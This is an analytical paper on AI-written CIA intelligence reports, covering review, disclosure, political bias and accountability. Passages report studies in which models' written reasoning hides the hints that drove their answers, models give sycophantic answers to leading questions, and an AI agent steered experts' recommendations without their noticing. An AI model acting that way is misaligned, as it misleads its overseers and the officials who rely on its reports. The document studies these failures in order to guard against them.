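Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a note that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time. Other studies found that these models are still more faithful than models that don't reason at length.

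The 20% figure may be too pessimistic for a long report. A model can follow a hint without writing out any reasoning, but *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. Counting the weeks between 12 March and 1 June is a step that needs it. But the same paper also describes "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. A model might settle on "unlikely" after the first photograph and then write two pages that appear to weigh the minister's motives.

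*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews research suggesting that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure, so an agency would have to measure it on its own work. One study in that review found that the model's working may be more faithful than the text the user sees, which is a good reason to keep the working even if policymakers never read it.

A reader can judge mistakes that are visible in the text, including whether the corrected paragraph follows from the evidence, without knowing how the model arrived at it. People also give reasons other than the ones that moved them, and an argument can be sound even if its author thought of it afterwards. But a reader cannot see which awkward cable the model ignored, or whether a sentence in its instructions pushed it towards "unlikely", and the objectivity standard is mainly about such influences.

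The better way to look for them is to change the input and run the system again. If the model still writes "unlikely" after someone removes the photographs, its judgment did not depend on them, even though the paragraph presents them as the main evidence. A suspicious instruction can be tested the same way.

### Leading questions

A policymaker who asks "Why is the minister preparing a test?" assumes that he is preparing one. An experienced analyst would probably point this out. Language models tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy, so a model may explain preparations that nobody has observed.

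*SWAY* (2026) measured the tendency in six models by nudging them towards a view and then away from it. A positive score means that a model agreed with the view more after the nudge towards it. Scores were mostly positive on all three sets of questions. On moral judgments about everyday disputes, the averages ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet to 0.52 for a model from the French developer Mistral. They were higher when models judged which of two answers was better, at 0.25 for Claude Opus and 1.35 for Mistral's model, probably because those judgments were the most ambiguous. However, Claude Haiku tended to push back when a strongly worded question pressed a view on a contested topic. Newer models may do better, but the effect was strongest on ambiguous questions, and intelligence questions are also ambiguous.

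The way a situation is described can affect a model's response even if the user expresses no opinion. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave models geopolitical scenarios framed as either gains or losses. The models usually took more risk when the scenario was framed as a loss, with two exceptions, both in a trade scenario. The effect was moderate. The models tended to match an opponent's move in the loss versions and to negotiate in the gain versions. In the English-language scenarios, they chose to escalate in only one of more than 700 decisions. The models were choosing actions, not making intelligence judgments, so these results are only indirect evidence that framing would affect a report.

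*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested AI models on the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict, giving them only the information available at each point. Their answers often drew on military posture and material constraints, not just public rhetoric, but were less reliable on politically ambiguous questions with many actors. A question about what a minister really wants is closer to those political questions.

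The CIA could copy the design of *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), which gave agents a packet with 31 historical cases, 76 expert assessments and 736 simulation runs about a possible attack on an island. One version of the packet named China and Taiwan, another Turkey and Cyprus, and a third only State A and State B. The data were identical, so any consistent difference between the answers must come from the names.

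An agency could test the wording of a question in the same way. Suppose it runs the missile file 20 times with a neutral question and 20 times with the policymaker's leading one, and the model answers "unlikely" 16 times to the neutral question and 9 times to the leading one. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear only about 5% of the time. This result would justify a larger test, and the agency should use the neutral question in the meantime.

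### Political pressure on people

ICD 203 forbids analysts to shape an assessment to advance an agenda, please an audience or support a policy. Much of the recent evidence of pressure on analysts comes from critics of the Trump administration. In *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, a November 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, Representative Jim Himes said there was evidence that analysts hesitate to write on controversial topics. Himes, a Democrat, will chair the House intelligence committee from January. According to the story, at least two of the people the administration fired had worked on an assessment that contradicted White House policy on Venezuela.

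Outside the Beltway's *CIA Concerns* (2026) quotes a report by Shane Harris in The Atlantic on an annual survey by the CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity. The number of employees worried about political influence on analysis had risen significantly since Trump returned to office. But the survey is voluntary and unpublished, and Harris did not know how many people had answered, so the size of the problem is unclear.

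The administration says it is removing bias that was already there, and the CIA (2026) gave this as a reason when its director ordered 19 products retracted or revised in February. The Signal's *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias* (2026) quotes Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, praising the decision. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that a politically appointed board appeared to be dictating which analysis was acceptable. Both sides think politics has distorted human analysts' work or threatens to, but they disagree about whose politics is responsible.

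### Whether a machine would be more independent

This makes an AI analyst sound attractive. A model has no salary, security clearance or promotion to lose, so nobody can frighten it into changing a judgment. An agency can give it the same instructions for assessing friendly and hostile governments and test whether it applies them evenly. If analysts avoid a subject because they fear for their jobs, a model can at least draft a report on it.

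The reply is that whoever chooses the model, its instructions and its documents can tilt every report at once. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026), a former CIA analyst and a strong critic of the administration, divides politicisation into four types that are useful for testing this reply.

- Direct manipulation is a demand to change a conclusion. In 1967 General William Westmoreland reduced estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam over the objections of a CIA analyst, Samuel Adams. With an AI system, an official could get the same result by adding a sentence to its standing instructions, and there might be no Adams to object.
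- Indirect politicisation conveys the desired answer through repeated requests and the choice of questions. The evidence on sycophancy suggests that this would work on models too.
- Cherry-picking leaves the analysis alone and promotes the reporting that suits a policy. In an AI system, someone could do this by choosing which documents the search step can find. Every endnote in the resulting report could still be correct.
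- Retaliation punishes people for unwelcome conclusions. It does not work on a model, but it still works on the staff who choose, instruct and check the model.

So AI removes only part of one type. It also makes bias harder to notice. Human analysts have different biases, and colleagues can catch some of them when they coordinate a draft. If one instruction biases every report in the same way, a policymaker may mistake the agreement between reports for confirmation.

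Good formatting would also become less reassuring. Curlee describes a three-page CIA note on China that the White House released in July 2026. It had no date, serial number, authoring office, source descriptors or the usual language of estimates, so an experienced reader could see that something was wrong. A language model can add source descriptors and cautious estimates to a slanted note in seconds.

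Software can leave a record, which gives defenders of AI a good answer to some of this. Curlee thinks that indirect politicisation is probably the hardest type to prove, because it works by suggestion. A hint in a meeting may leave no trace, but an instruction to a model is a piece of text. An investigator with the instructions, the model and the list of searchable documents could delete one suspicious sentence, run the system again and see whether the judgment changes, which is impossible with a human analyst who has already heard the hint.

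That advantage depends on whether the agency keeps those records and whether someone independent can use them. ICD 203 gives ODNI an ombuds who can start inquiries into politicisation, but the procedure relies heavily on analysts to raise concerns. If no analyst works on a report, there may be nobody to complain. Curlee also objects that the ombuds reports to officials who may be the source of the pressure, and wants Congress to give the office the protections of an inspector general. Without some outside access, the argument that a model can't be intimidated is weaker than the reply that it can't resign or call a member of Congress.

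### Federal rules on ideological bias in AI

The government already has rules on bias in the AI it buys. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should give truthful answers and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. ICD 203 sets a similar standard for analysts. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model should not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

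*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum issued in December by the White House budget office (OMB), requires agencies to put the principles into new contracts and give users a way to report violations. Agencies may also ask a supplier for a model's standing instructions and bias test results. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. More important for the CIA, the requirements do not apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow them there as far as practicable.

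The neutrality principle also has a gap when applied to intelligence reports. It forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the end user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. If a CIA manager adds a slanted instruction, the developer hasn't violated the principle. The manager can see the instruction, but the policymaker who reads the report can't.

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, covers national security agencies. It forbids them to develop or use AI to "embed ideological bias", so it applies to the manager as well as the developer. But it doesn't define ideological bias, and the agencies that enforce it answer to the president. It also directs agencies, as far as the law permits and subject to temporary waivers, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Although a model has no career to protect,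 its developer might adjust it to suit whoever is in office in order to keep those contracts.

Paired tests would be better evidence of objectivity than a supplier's promise. OMB's memorandum mentions pairs of prompts on political topics as one way to test for bias. The CIA could give its system two versions of the same file, one with evidence that favours the administration's policy and one with equally strong evidence against it, and check whether the system requires the same amount of proof in both.

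## Reviewing the report and telling readers how it was made

Someone has to check the citations, the probability words and the reasoning before an official acts on a report. When an analyst writes the report, colleagues and managers do much of this checking during coordination and review. An agency that has a model write the draft must reconsider who reads what, and when. The official can't tell from the text how the report was reviewed, so the agency also has to disclose that.

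### Where people can come in

People can intervene by choosing the question, approving the sources, editing the draft, releasing the report, or checking a sample of reports that have already gone out.

Whoever chooses the question can remove a false assumption, such as the assumption in "Why is the minister preparing a test?" that the minister is preparing one, and can also decide not to use the AI on a subject. ODNI supports that second decision in ICD 505 by requiring each agency to have a process for approving an AI system and making sure that it suits the intended use. Approval to translate cables should therefore not count as approval to forecast missile tests.

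An official can approve sources in advance by deciding which databases the system may search. That takes one meeting and keeps out sources already known to be unreliable. An analyst can also check the documents the system has retrieved for a particular report before the model starts writing. In the missile test example, the analyst might notice that the December assessment is missing, or that two cables describe the same source.

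An editor can catch more errors than anyone else, but only by reading the sources as well as the draft. Someone who reads only the draft will notice contradictions, vague forecasts and a missing alternative, but not a relevant cable that the model didn't use.

The officer who releases the report has less time and can rarely repair a bad report, but can stop it. This officer should ask different questions: who is likely to act on the report, what happens if it is wrong, and whether anyone has read the sources behind the main claim.

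Sampling after release means thoroughly checking some of the reports that readers already have. ICD 505 requires a version of this, since agencies must audit their AI periodically. Like spot checks of citations, sampling is better for judging a system than for protecting the reader of any one report. If reviewers check ten of every 200 reports, a dangerous one has a 5% chance of being checked.

How much of this is compatible with "no human involvement", the phrase from Semafor's headline story, depends on whether the phrase means that nobody helped to write the text or that nobody touched the report between the system's launch and the reader's inbox.

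| Review point | What people can catch there | Possible if AI wrote the text alone? | Possible if nobody touched the report before delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | False assumptions, unsuitable subjects | Yes | Only as a standing instruction |
| Approving sources | Bad databases, missing documents, repeated sources | Yes | Only as a list approved in advance |
| Editing the draft | Unsupported claims, weak reasoning, wrong probability words | No, if the editor changes the text | No |
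| Releasing the report | Unchecked claims with serious consequences, missing notices | Yes | No |
| Sampling after release | Recurring errors | Yes | Yes |

Even in the strictest case, people built the system and chose who gets its reports. They just never saw this one.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, and American forces nearly boarded the ship because of it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

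Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account of how the report was made. An analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest, and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated the result.

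The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. According to the CNN passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials "dug deeper into the report" just before the operation, learned that AI had helped generate it, and found the chatbot's mistake. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

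CNN's passage identifies the people who found the error only as officials, and does not credit the analyst or an automatic safeguard. Some shorter accounts are unclear about who made the error. The summary line of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, whereas CNN and Ruberry's *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (2026) attribute it to the chatbot. This matters for review because a misread manifest needs a colleague to reread it, while an analyst who passes on a chatbot's answer may never have formed a view of the cargo at all.

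CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The chatbot's access to classified databases suggests that it was not an ordinary public one. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to CNN's questions. It is also unknown whether a second person read the report before the analyst sent it out.

The case is a poor guide to the CIA's report in one respect, because this was a military report with a human author. That author chose the question, supplied the material, read the answer and released the report, and the error still went through. Involving a person at every step therefore doesn't ensure that errors are caught. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, points to the format, which apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional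 intelligence product. Officers learn to trust that format because of the work that normally goes into such reports, but here the AI copied the format without doing that work.

The late discovery is also less reassuring than it sounds. Officials rechecked the report because they were about to board a foreign ship. If it had only persuaded a few people that China was arming an enemy, no one would have had as strong a reason to recheck it.

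However, we can't infer from one near miss how often AI-assisted reports are wrong, or whether they are wrong more often than other reports. Intelligence errors also happen without AI, as when the defector Curveball misled the US government about Iraq. Since CNN's sources are anonymous, outsiders can't check the details. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), so a fuller account may follow.

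Finding an error also doesn't help if the person who decides never hears about it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation of a missile strike on an Iranian school in late February. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. An intelligence analyst had noted that the site was a school, but the people planning the strike missed the note, and the military's computer systems did not exchange information properly. A comment in a separate database may go unread, so a reviewer of AI-written reports needs the power to stop a release.

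### How well people check AI output

People often accept a machine's wrong answer when they would have got the right one themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to 46%. An agency therefore can't assume that a senior analyst will reject a model's mistaken judgment.

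*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, tested a task closer to intelligence work. Business consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to decide which of a company's brands deserved investment. The spreadsheet alone suggested the wrong answer, which details in the interviews corrected. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI chose correctly, compared with between 60% and 70% of those who used GPT-4. Current models would probably solve that case, but intelligence analysts face similar problems, such as a satellite photograph that means something different once the analyst reads an old cable.

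People in those experiments accepted wrong answers. Reviewers also miss problems because software failed to flag them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students who never had it noticed 97% of those events. If an agency adds a citation checker, its editors may therefore check only the citations it flags. The agency can measure this by planting a few errors that the checker misses and seeing whether editors catch them.

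Better AI makes the remaining errors harder to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a target object in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen baggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a report is a different task, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with intelligence editors. Still, an editor who has passed 99 sound reports in a row is unlikely to read the hundredth with much suspicion. Planted errors help here too, because they give the editor errors to find more regularly.

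The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images with help from AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases its bad advice made them abandon an estimate that had been right. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it did seem to make the resulting errors worse. The study is too small to settle much, but it doesn't support the idea that a rushed reviewer is as good as an unhurried one.

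Making people think before they accept an AI's advice is a reasonably well-supported way to reduce over-reliance on it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that do this, for example by making people decide before they see the advice. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an agency that asks its reviewers which design they prefer may choose a less effective one.

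For the missile test, the reviewer would read the main sources and write down a probability before opening the model's draft. If the reviewer wrote 45% and the draft has "very unlikely", there is a specific disagreement to discuss. That disagreement would have been much less likely to surface if the reviewer had read the draft first. The method takes more time than ordinary editing, so it is mainly worth using for key judgments.

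### How consistently people apply the standards

Even careful reviewers may disagree about whether a report meets ICD 203. ODNI's evaluators use a 26-page guide to rate a product on each tradecraft standard. They score eight of the nine standards from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) and use separate labels for the ninth, accuracy. Two raters assess a product together and agree on a result, and a third checks the quality of their work.

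van Gelder, whose research group tested the scale, reports that agreement was poor when individuals used it alone. It became reasonable when the group combined the scores of three people who had worked independently. A standard formula from test theory shows why numbers help:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters. If r were 0.4, an invented but plausible value for mediocre agreement, three raters would reach 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67. The formula assumes that the raters don't influence each other. ODNI's first two raters discuss the product before they settle on a score, so a confident one can sway the other, and the gain may be smaller. The group's experiments also took place outside the intelligence community, and outsiders don't know how consistent ODNI's own raters are.

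The raters in the group's study thought the scale encouraged box-ticking, in which a tired rater looks for signs of a good argument without asking whether the argument is good. To score how well a report separates assumptions from facts, a rater has to work out what the assumptions are, which is much harder than counting the sentences that begin "we assume". The problem is worse for AI-written reports because a language model can easily produce such sentences, so a box-ticking rater would give many bad reports high marks. However, a second study by the same group found that the scale's results broadly matched those of experts who judged quality in a different way.

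Adding up the scores makes matters worse, because a high total can hide a failure on one standard. The eight numbered standards give a maximum of 24 points. A report with 0 for logical argument and 3 for everything else would get 21, or 88%, and a manager who saw only the total would think it excellent. Van Gelder favours requiring a minimum score in essentials such as logic before a product can earn a high overall grade. An agency that sets a pass mark for AI drafts should do the same.

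He also distinguishes between confirming that a report has every required quality and looking for specific faults. Confirming every quality means using the full scale, which may take nearly as much thought as writing the report. An expert can look for faults much faster, and this tells a releasing officer whether anything in the report should stop its release. The full scale is better for the periodic sample, where the agency wants to compare systems or track one over time.

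### AI as a reviewer

Ellis expects AI co-workers to compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. A model can check every report without tiring and give the analyst comments within minutes. Evidence suggests that models are good at finding other models' mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. On real errors in AI-written code, evaluators preferred its criticism to that of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model found more bugs than the reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms.

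Models have become far better at code since then, but it is unclear whether that success carries over to intelligence. A programmer can run the program to see whether a reported bug is real, but an analyst has no comparable way to test a claim about a foreign ministry.

A reviewing model can also miss errors for the same reasons the writer made them. Suppose it catches 80% of errors when its mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, but half of the writer's errors come from something that would mislead both, such as a planted document or an unusual product name on a manifest. If the reviewer misses all of those, it catches only 80% of the other half, or 40% of the total. In the ship case, a second run of the same chatbot on the same manifest might well have confirmed the finding of nuclear components. Using a model from another developer should help somewhat, but giving the reviewer different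 material helps more. For example, it could search for evidence against the conclusion without seeing the writer's argument.

Adding a person to a good AI reviewer does not always improve the review. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI outperformed people. People probably sometimes overruled good advice and sometimes followed bad advice.

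This suggests dividing the work by task. Software and models can do the mechanical checks, and people should do whatever the agency has shown they do better. For now, that plausibly includes judgments that depend on knowledge outside the file. An agency should test that assumption now and then, since it may not stay true.

An AI can review a report produced with "no human involvement", so the CIA could truthfully describe a report as reviewed even if no person had read it. The word "reviewed" therefore means little unless the agency says who or what did the reviewing.

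### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose that a system writes 200 reports a day and that a person needs two hours to review each one. With an eight-hour day,

200 × 2 / 8 = 50

people have to do nothing else. If the system also runs at weekends and each reviewer works 220 days a year, the agency needs about 83 people on its staff. Two hours is not generous, either. At the pace of Hirsch and colleagues' annotators, it covers about 12 citations, and checking all 40 in each report would take 167 people a day. Having three people independently rate each report for two hours would take 150.

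The agency can save much of this time by reviewing some reports more closely than others. If 20 of the 200 deal with matters on which someone might act quickly, reviewers can spend seven hours on each of those, enough to check every citation, and half an hour on each of the rest. That takes 140 + 90 = 230 hours, or 29 people. Choosing the 20 is hard. Subject is a better guide than the model's stated confidence, because the chatbot in the ship case may have expressed complete confidence. A report that could start a military operation should get the seven-hour review, however confident its wording.

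No level of staffing removes every error. If ten of the 200 daily reports contain a serious mistake and reviewers catch 70% of them, three bad reports go out every day, or about 1,100 a year. After the ship case, the senators demanded in their letter, as quoted by IANS, that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". That is a sensible aim for the few reports that might lead to an attack, because several people can check every claim in them. It isn't achievable for 200 routine reports a day, whether AI or people write them.

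An agency can also send fewer reports. Policymakers may not need all 200 reports that a model can write in a day, and if the CIA can afford ten reviewers, it might reasonably release only the 40 reports a day that they can review.

### What readers have to be told

ICD 505 requires agencies to inform recipients when they receive intelligence community data that the community's AI "produced or substantially influenced". This includes a report that a model wrote. Agencies are exempt only if "operational, sources and methods protection, or security considerations prevent notification".

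"Prevent" is a strong word. Naming the model might reveal a secret contract or capability, and describing its search tools might reveal what the CIA collects. Those risks justify leaving out the name and the tools, but they rarely justify hiding that AI wrote the report from a reader whom the agency trusts with it. The directive doesn't require anyone to record or approve the use of an exception, so when a report has no AI notice, a reader can't tell whether a person wrote it or someone left the notice out.

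ODNI gives a watermark as one example of a notice. In ordinary office use, a watermark is a visible mark across the page. AI researchers also use the term for a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words, which software can detect. Only the visible mark fits the purpose of the clause, because a hidden pattern doesn't inform readers. A hidden pattern may help an investigator, but heavy editing can destroy it.

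"Substantially influenced" is harder to apply, because ODNI doesn't define it. Correcting a comma surely doesn't count, but machine-translating the cable behind the key judgment probably does, since a mistranslated verb could reverse the judgment. Once every analyst has an AI co-worker, most reports will arguably qualify, and readers learn nothing from a notice that appears on every report. The sensible response is to make the notice more specific. In the ship case, "AI helped to format this report" would have been true but useless, because officials needed to know that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that no specialist had confirmed it.

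The AI Framework, which NSPM-11 probably rescinded in June 2026, had a narrower rule that, in substance, barred agencies from producing and disseminating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without enough warning for readers to recognise this. While the rule applied, the CIA could not have waived it under ICD 505, because waivers cover only the minimum risk practices.

The word "solely" is open to dispute. If an analyst changes two words in a model's draft, a lawyer could argue that the report is no longer based solely on AI output. But the analyst has added nothing to the evidence or the judgment, so the reader needs the warning as much as before. Someone could also argue that a report drawing on 40 real cables is based on the cables. That reading would exempt nearly every system that searches for documents, so the rule would rarely apply. ICD 505's own notice clause avoids both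 arguments, since "substantially influenced" covers a lightly edited draft and doesn't depend on what the AI read.

A bare label can also make readers more suspicious without helping them judge accuracy. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that readers rated news headlines with an AI label as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false. Policymakers are not ordinary news readers, but an official who sees only "written by AI" is in much the same position. The official can discount the whole report or ignore the label, and neither helps in deciding whether a missile test is coming.

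### A sample notice

A useful notice covers what the AI did, what people checked, what they left unchecked, and how reliable the system has been. For the missile test report, it could look like this, with invented figures:

> An AI language model chose the sources, reached the judgments and wrote the text of this report. An analyst read the eight sources behind the key judgments and set the confidence level. Nobody has checked the other 32 citations. When analysts checked 300 of this system's citations in February, 15 did not support the text. For questions, or before acting on this report, call [office and number].

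An official can use the error rate, though it may look like an admission that no agency would print. With 5% of citations bad, the 32 unchecked ones probably include one or two errors. If the agency hasn't measured the rate, it should say so in the notice.

A report that went straight from the system to the reader needs a blunter version:

> An AI wrote this report, and no person read it before release. Software confirmed that the cited documents exist but not that they support the text. An analyst should review the report before anyone acts on it.

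The notice that AI wrote the report belongs above the key judgments, where a hurried reader will see it. The model version, settings and prompt can go in an endnote.

A notice that AI wrote a report can also get lost when someone copies part of the report. If an aide copies only the judgment about the minister's missile test into a briefing paper, a cabinet member may read it as something "the CIA says". US agencies already prevent this problem with secrecy by marking the classification of each paragraph as well as the whole document. They could mark AI-written judgments the same way, with a few letters that are copied along with the sentence. A briefer who presents the judgment aloud has to say that AI wrote it.

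## Deciding who answers for an error

Ellis said in April that the CIA would make sure "human beings are the ones making key decisions", according to Politico. The CIA could keep that promise and still have nobody responsible for a report's conclusions, even though someone should be able to answer for a wrong report if humans make the key decisions.

### The decisions people might keep

At least four decisions lie between a question and an action.

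| Decision | In the missile test example | Who makes it when an analyst writes the report |
|---|---|---|
| What to ask | Will the ministry test a missile before 1 June? | A policymaker, manager or analyst |
| What to conclude | A test is unlikely | The analyst, after colleagues and managers have argued about it |
| What to release | The assessment can go to the White House | A CIA manager |
| What to do about it | A ship that warns fishing boats of launches can go home | A policymaker or commander |

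Ellis may have meant any of these. But in the same speech, according to Defense One, he said that AI co-workers would help draft key judgments, which are a report's conclusions. People in Washington usually say that intelligence officers make judgments and policymakers make decisions. In that sense, Ellis's statement would still be true if a model chose the question, reached the conclusion and released the report, as long as a person decided what to do next.

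That version of the promise means little, because CIA analysts never decided where the ship should go. SCSP's summary of the speech supports a stronger version. It describes the aim as freeing officers from routine sifting so they can focus on things like "high-stakes judgment", which would leave at least some conclusions to people. But someone has to identify the high-stakes questions in advance, and that is difficult. The cargo manifest in the Chinese ship case probably looked routine until the military prepared to board the ship.

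Legaltech Monitor expects humans to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". "In the loop" usually means that a person approves each output, while "on the loop" means that a person supervises the system and steps in when something looks wrong. Ellis uses neither term in his published quotations, but "on the loop" fits his forecast that officers will manage teams of AI agents. A manager of 20 agents can stop any of them but won't personally reach all their conclusions.

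The phrase "key decisions" can cover many kinds of decisions. In his June speech, Ratcliffe used it for buying technology when he explained that the CIA was delegating purchasing authority to the people closest to the issue.

Would it be enough if people kept only the last decision? It can stop an error, as it did when officials looked behind the report on the Chinese ship. But a policymaker usually can't read the underlying cables, so the report's conclusion may settle the matter. Suppose that keeping the warning ship on station costs 1 unit and that a test without a warning costs 5. Keeping the ship is worthwhile if

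chance of a test × 5 > 1,

which means a chance above 20%. If the report puts the chance at 10%, a sensible policymaker sends the ship home. If the evidence really supported 50%, that was the wrong choice, although a human being made it freely and for good reasons.

Keeping the second decision under human control is also harder than it sounds. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, ran a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The participants didn't know this. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent also separately favoured one of the final recommendations, which had no clear effect. But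 the options it favoured at the four earlier points together predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have predicted 61%.

For anyone investigating an error, the participants' explanations are more worrying. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. The participants were not intelligence analysts, and following the agent was not a mistake because both options were reasonable. Still, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), a summary of the trial by Anthropic, whose agent the participants used, questions the usual assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter. An analyst could sincerely tell an investigator "that was my judgment"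 about a conclusion that a coin flip had largely determined, so the investigator would need the session log as well as the interview.

### What the directives say about responsibility

Under ODNI's ICD 505, intelligence staff "remain responsible and accountable" for what they conclude, decide or bring about with the help of "insights gleaned using AI". This clearly covers an analyst who asks a chatbot a question and writes up the answer, but it fits a report with no human author less well, because the rule is written for people who use AI to find insights.

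The clause probably applies even to a fully automatic report, although a lawyer could argue otherwise. "Remain" implies that staff keep the responsibility they had before the agency automated a task, and the previous sentence in the directive requires AI to "enable and enhance" their decisions. The directive also defines AI as a system that works towards "human-defined objectives", so a person must have set the objective. But the clause identifies those responsible only as "personnel", which covers a great many people.

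The directive's clause on challenging and rejecting an AI's findings also matters for blame, because an officer can't fairly answer for a draft they had no power to reject. But the clause doesn't require officers to use that power, so an officer who never looks at the draft doesn't violate the clause.

ICD 203 requires the head of each agency to ensure that the analytic products it produces and disseminates properly apply the standards. At the CIA, that is Ratcliffe. No director reads every report, so in practice "ensure" must mean running an organisation that usually gets them right. Ratcliffe has to answer for a wrong report as a minister answers for a department, but that doesn't mean he did anything wrong.

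Under the directive's accuracy standard, the message that readers receive should be "the one the analyst intended to send". An analyst who writes "very unlikely" can correct a reader who takes it to mean "impossible". When a model writes the phrase, there is no analyst to ask, so the CIA has to appoint someone who can explain it on the agency's behalf.

In ICD 505, ODNI requires each agency to decide who, between the whole staff and the director, answers for an AI error. The agency must, through its chief AI officer, set up processes for "identifying accountability for" unexpected, inaccurate or unintentionally biased AI outputs, and for responding to them. The CIA has not published its process. ICD 505 calls the intelligence community's chief AI officer the "accountable official" for implementing the directive, but that officer does not answer for the conclusions in an agency's reports.

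### One wrong key judgment

Suppose the CIA uses an AI system to write short assessments, and in mid-March the system writes, "A missile test before 1 June is very unlikely." Its main evidence is that the launch site is empty. The system also retrieved a January cable reporting that the ministry had bought truck-mounted launchers, which would make an empty site almost meaningless as evidence, but the report doesn't mention the cable.

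A releasing officer reads the draft for 20 minutes and sends it out. A senior Pentagon official then orders the warning ship home. On 9 May a test missile comes down among fishing boats and kills three people.

The test alone doesn't prove that the report was wrong, because "very unlikely" events should happen 5% to 20% of the time. The error is the missing cable, because a competent analyst who had read it would have written "roughly even chance". That analyst would not have been to blame if no test had followed.

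In this invented case, the system had also left out an important piece of contrary evidence in 12 of 100 reports during a trial the previous November. The March report carried a notice at the top that an AI had written it and that nobody had read the sources.

| Who | What they could have known | What sanction exists |
|---|---|---|
| Official who commissioned the system | The trial result, and how little time releasing officers would have | Discipline, reassignment, dismissal |
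| Officer who released the report | That the cable was on the list of retrieved documents | Reprimand, poor appraisal, dismissal |
| CIA's chief AI officer | The trial result, and any similar complaints since | Reassignment or dismissal; ICD 505 sets no penalty |
| Director | That reports were going out after a short read of the draft alone | Public criticism, dismissal by the president |
| AI supplier | How often the model ignores contrary evidence in general, but not what was in this file | Contract remedies, loss of the contract |
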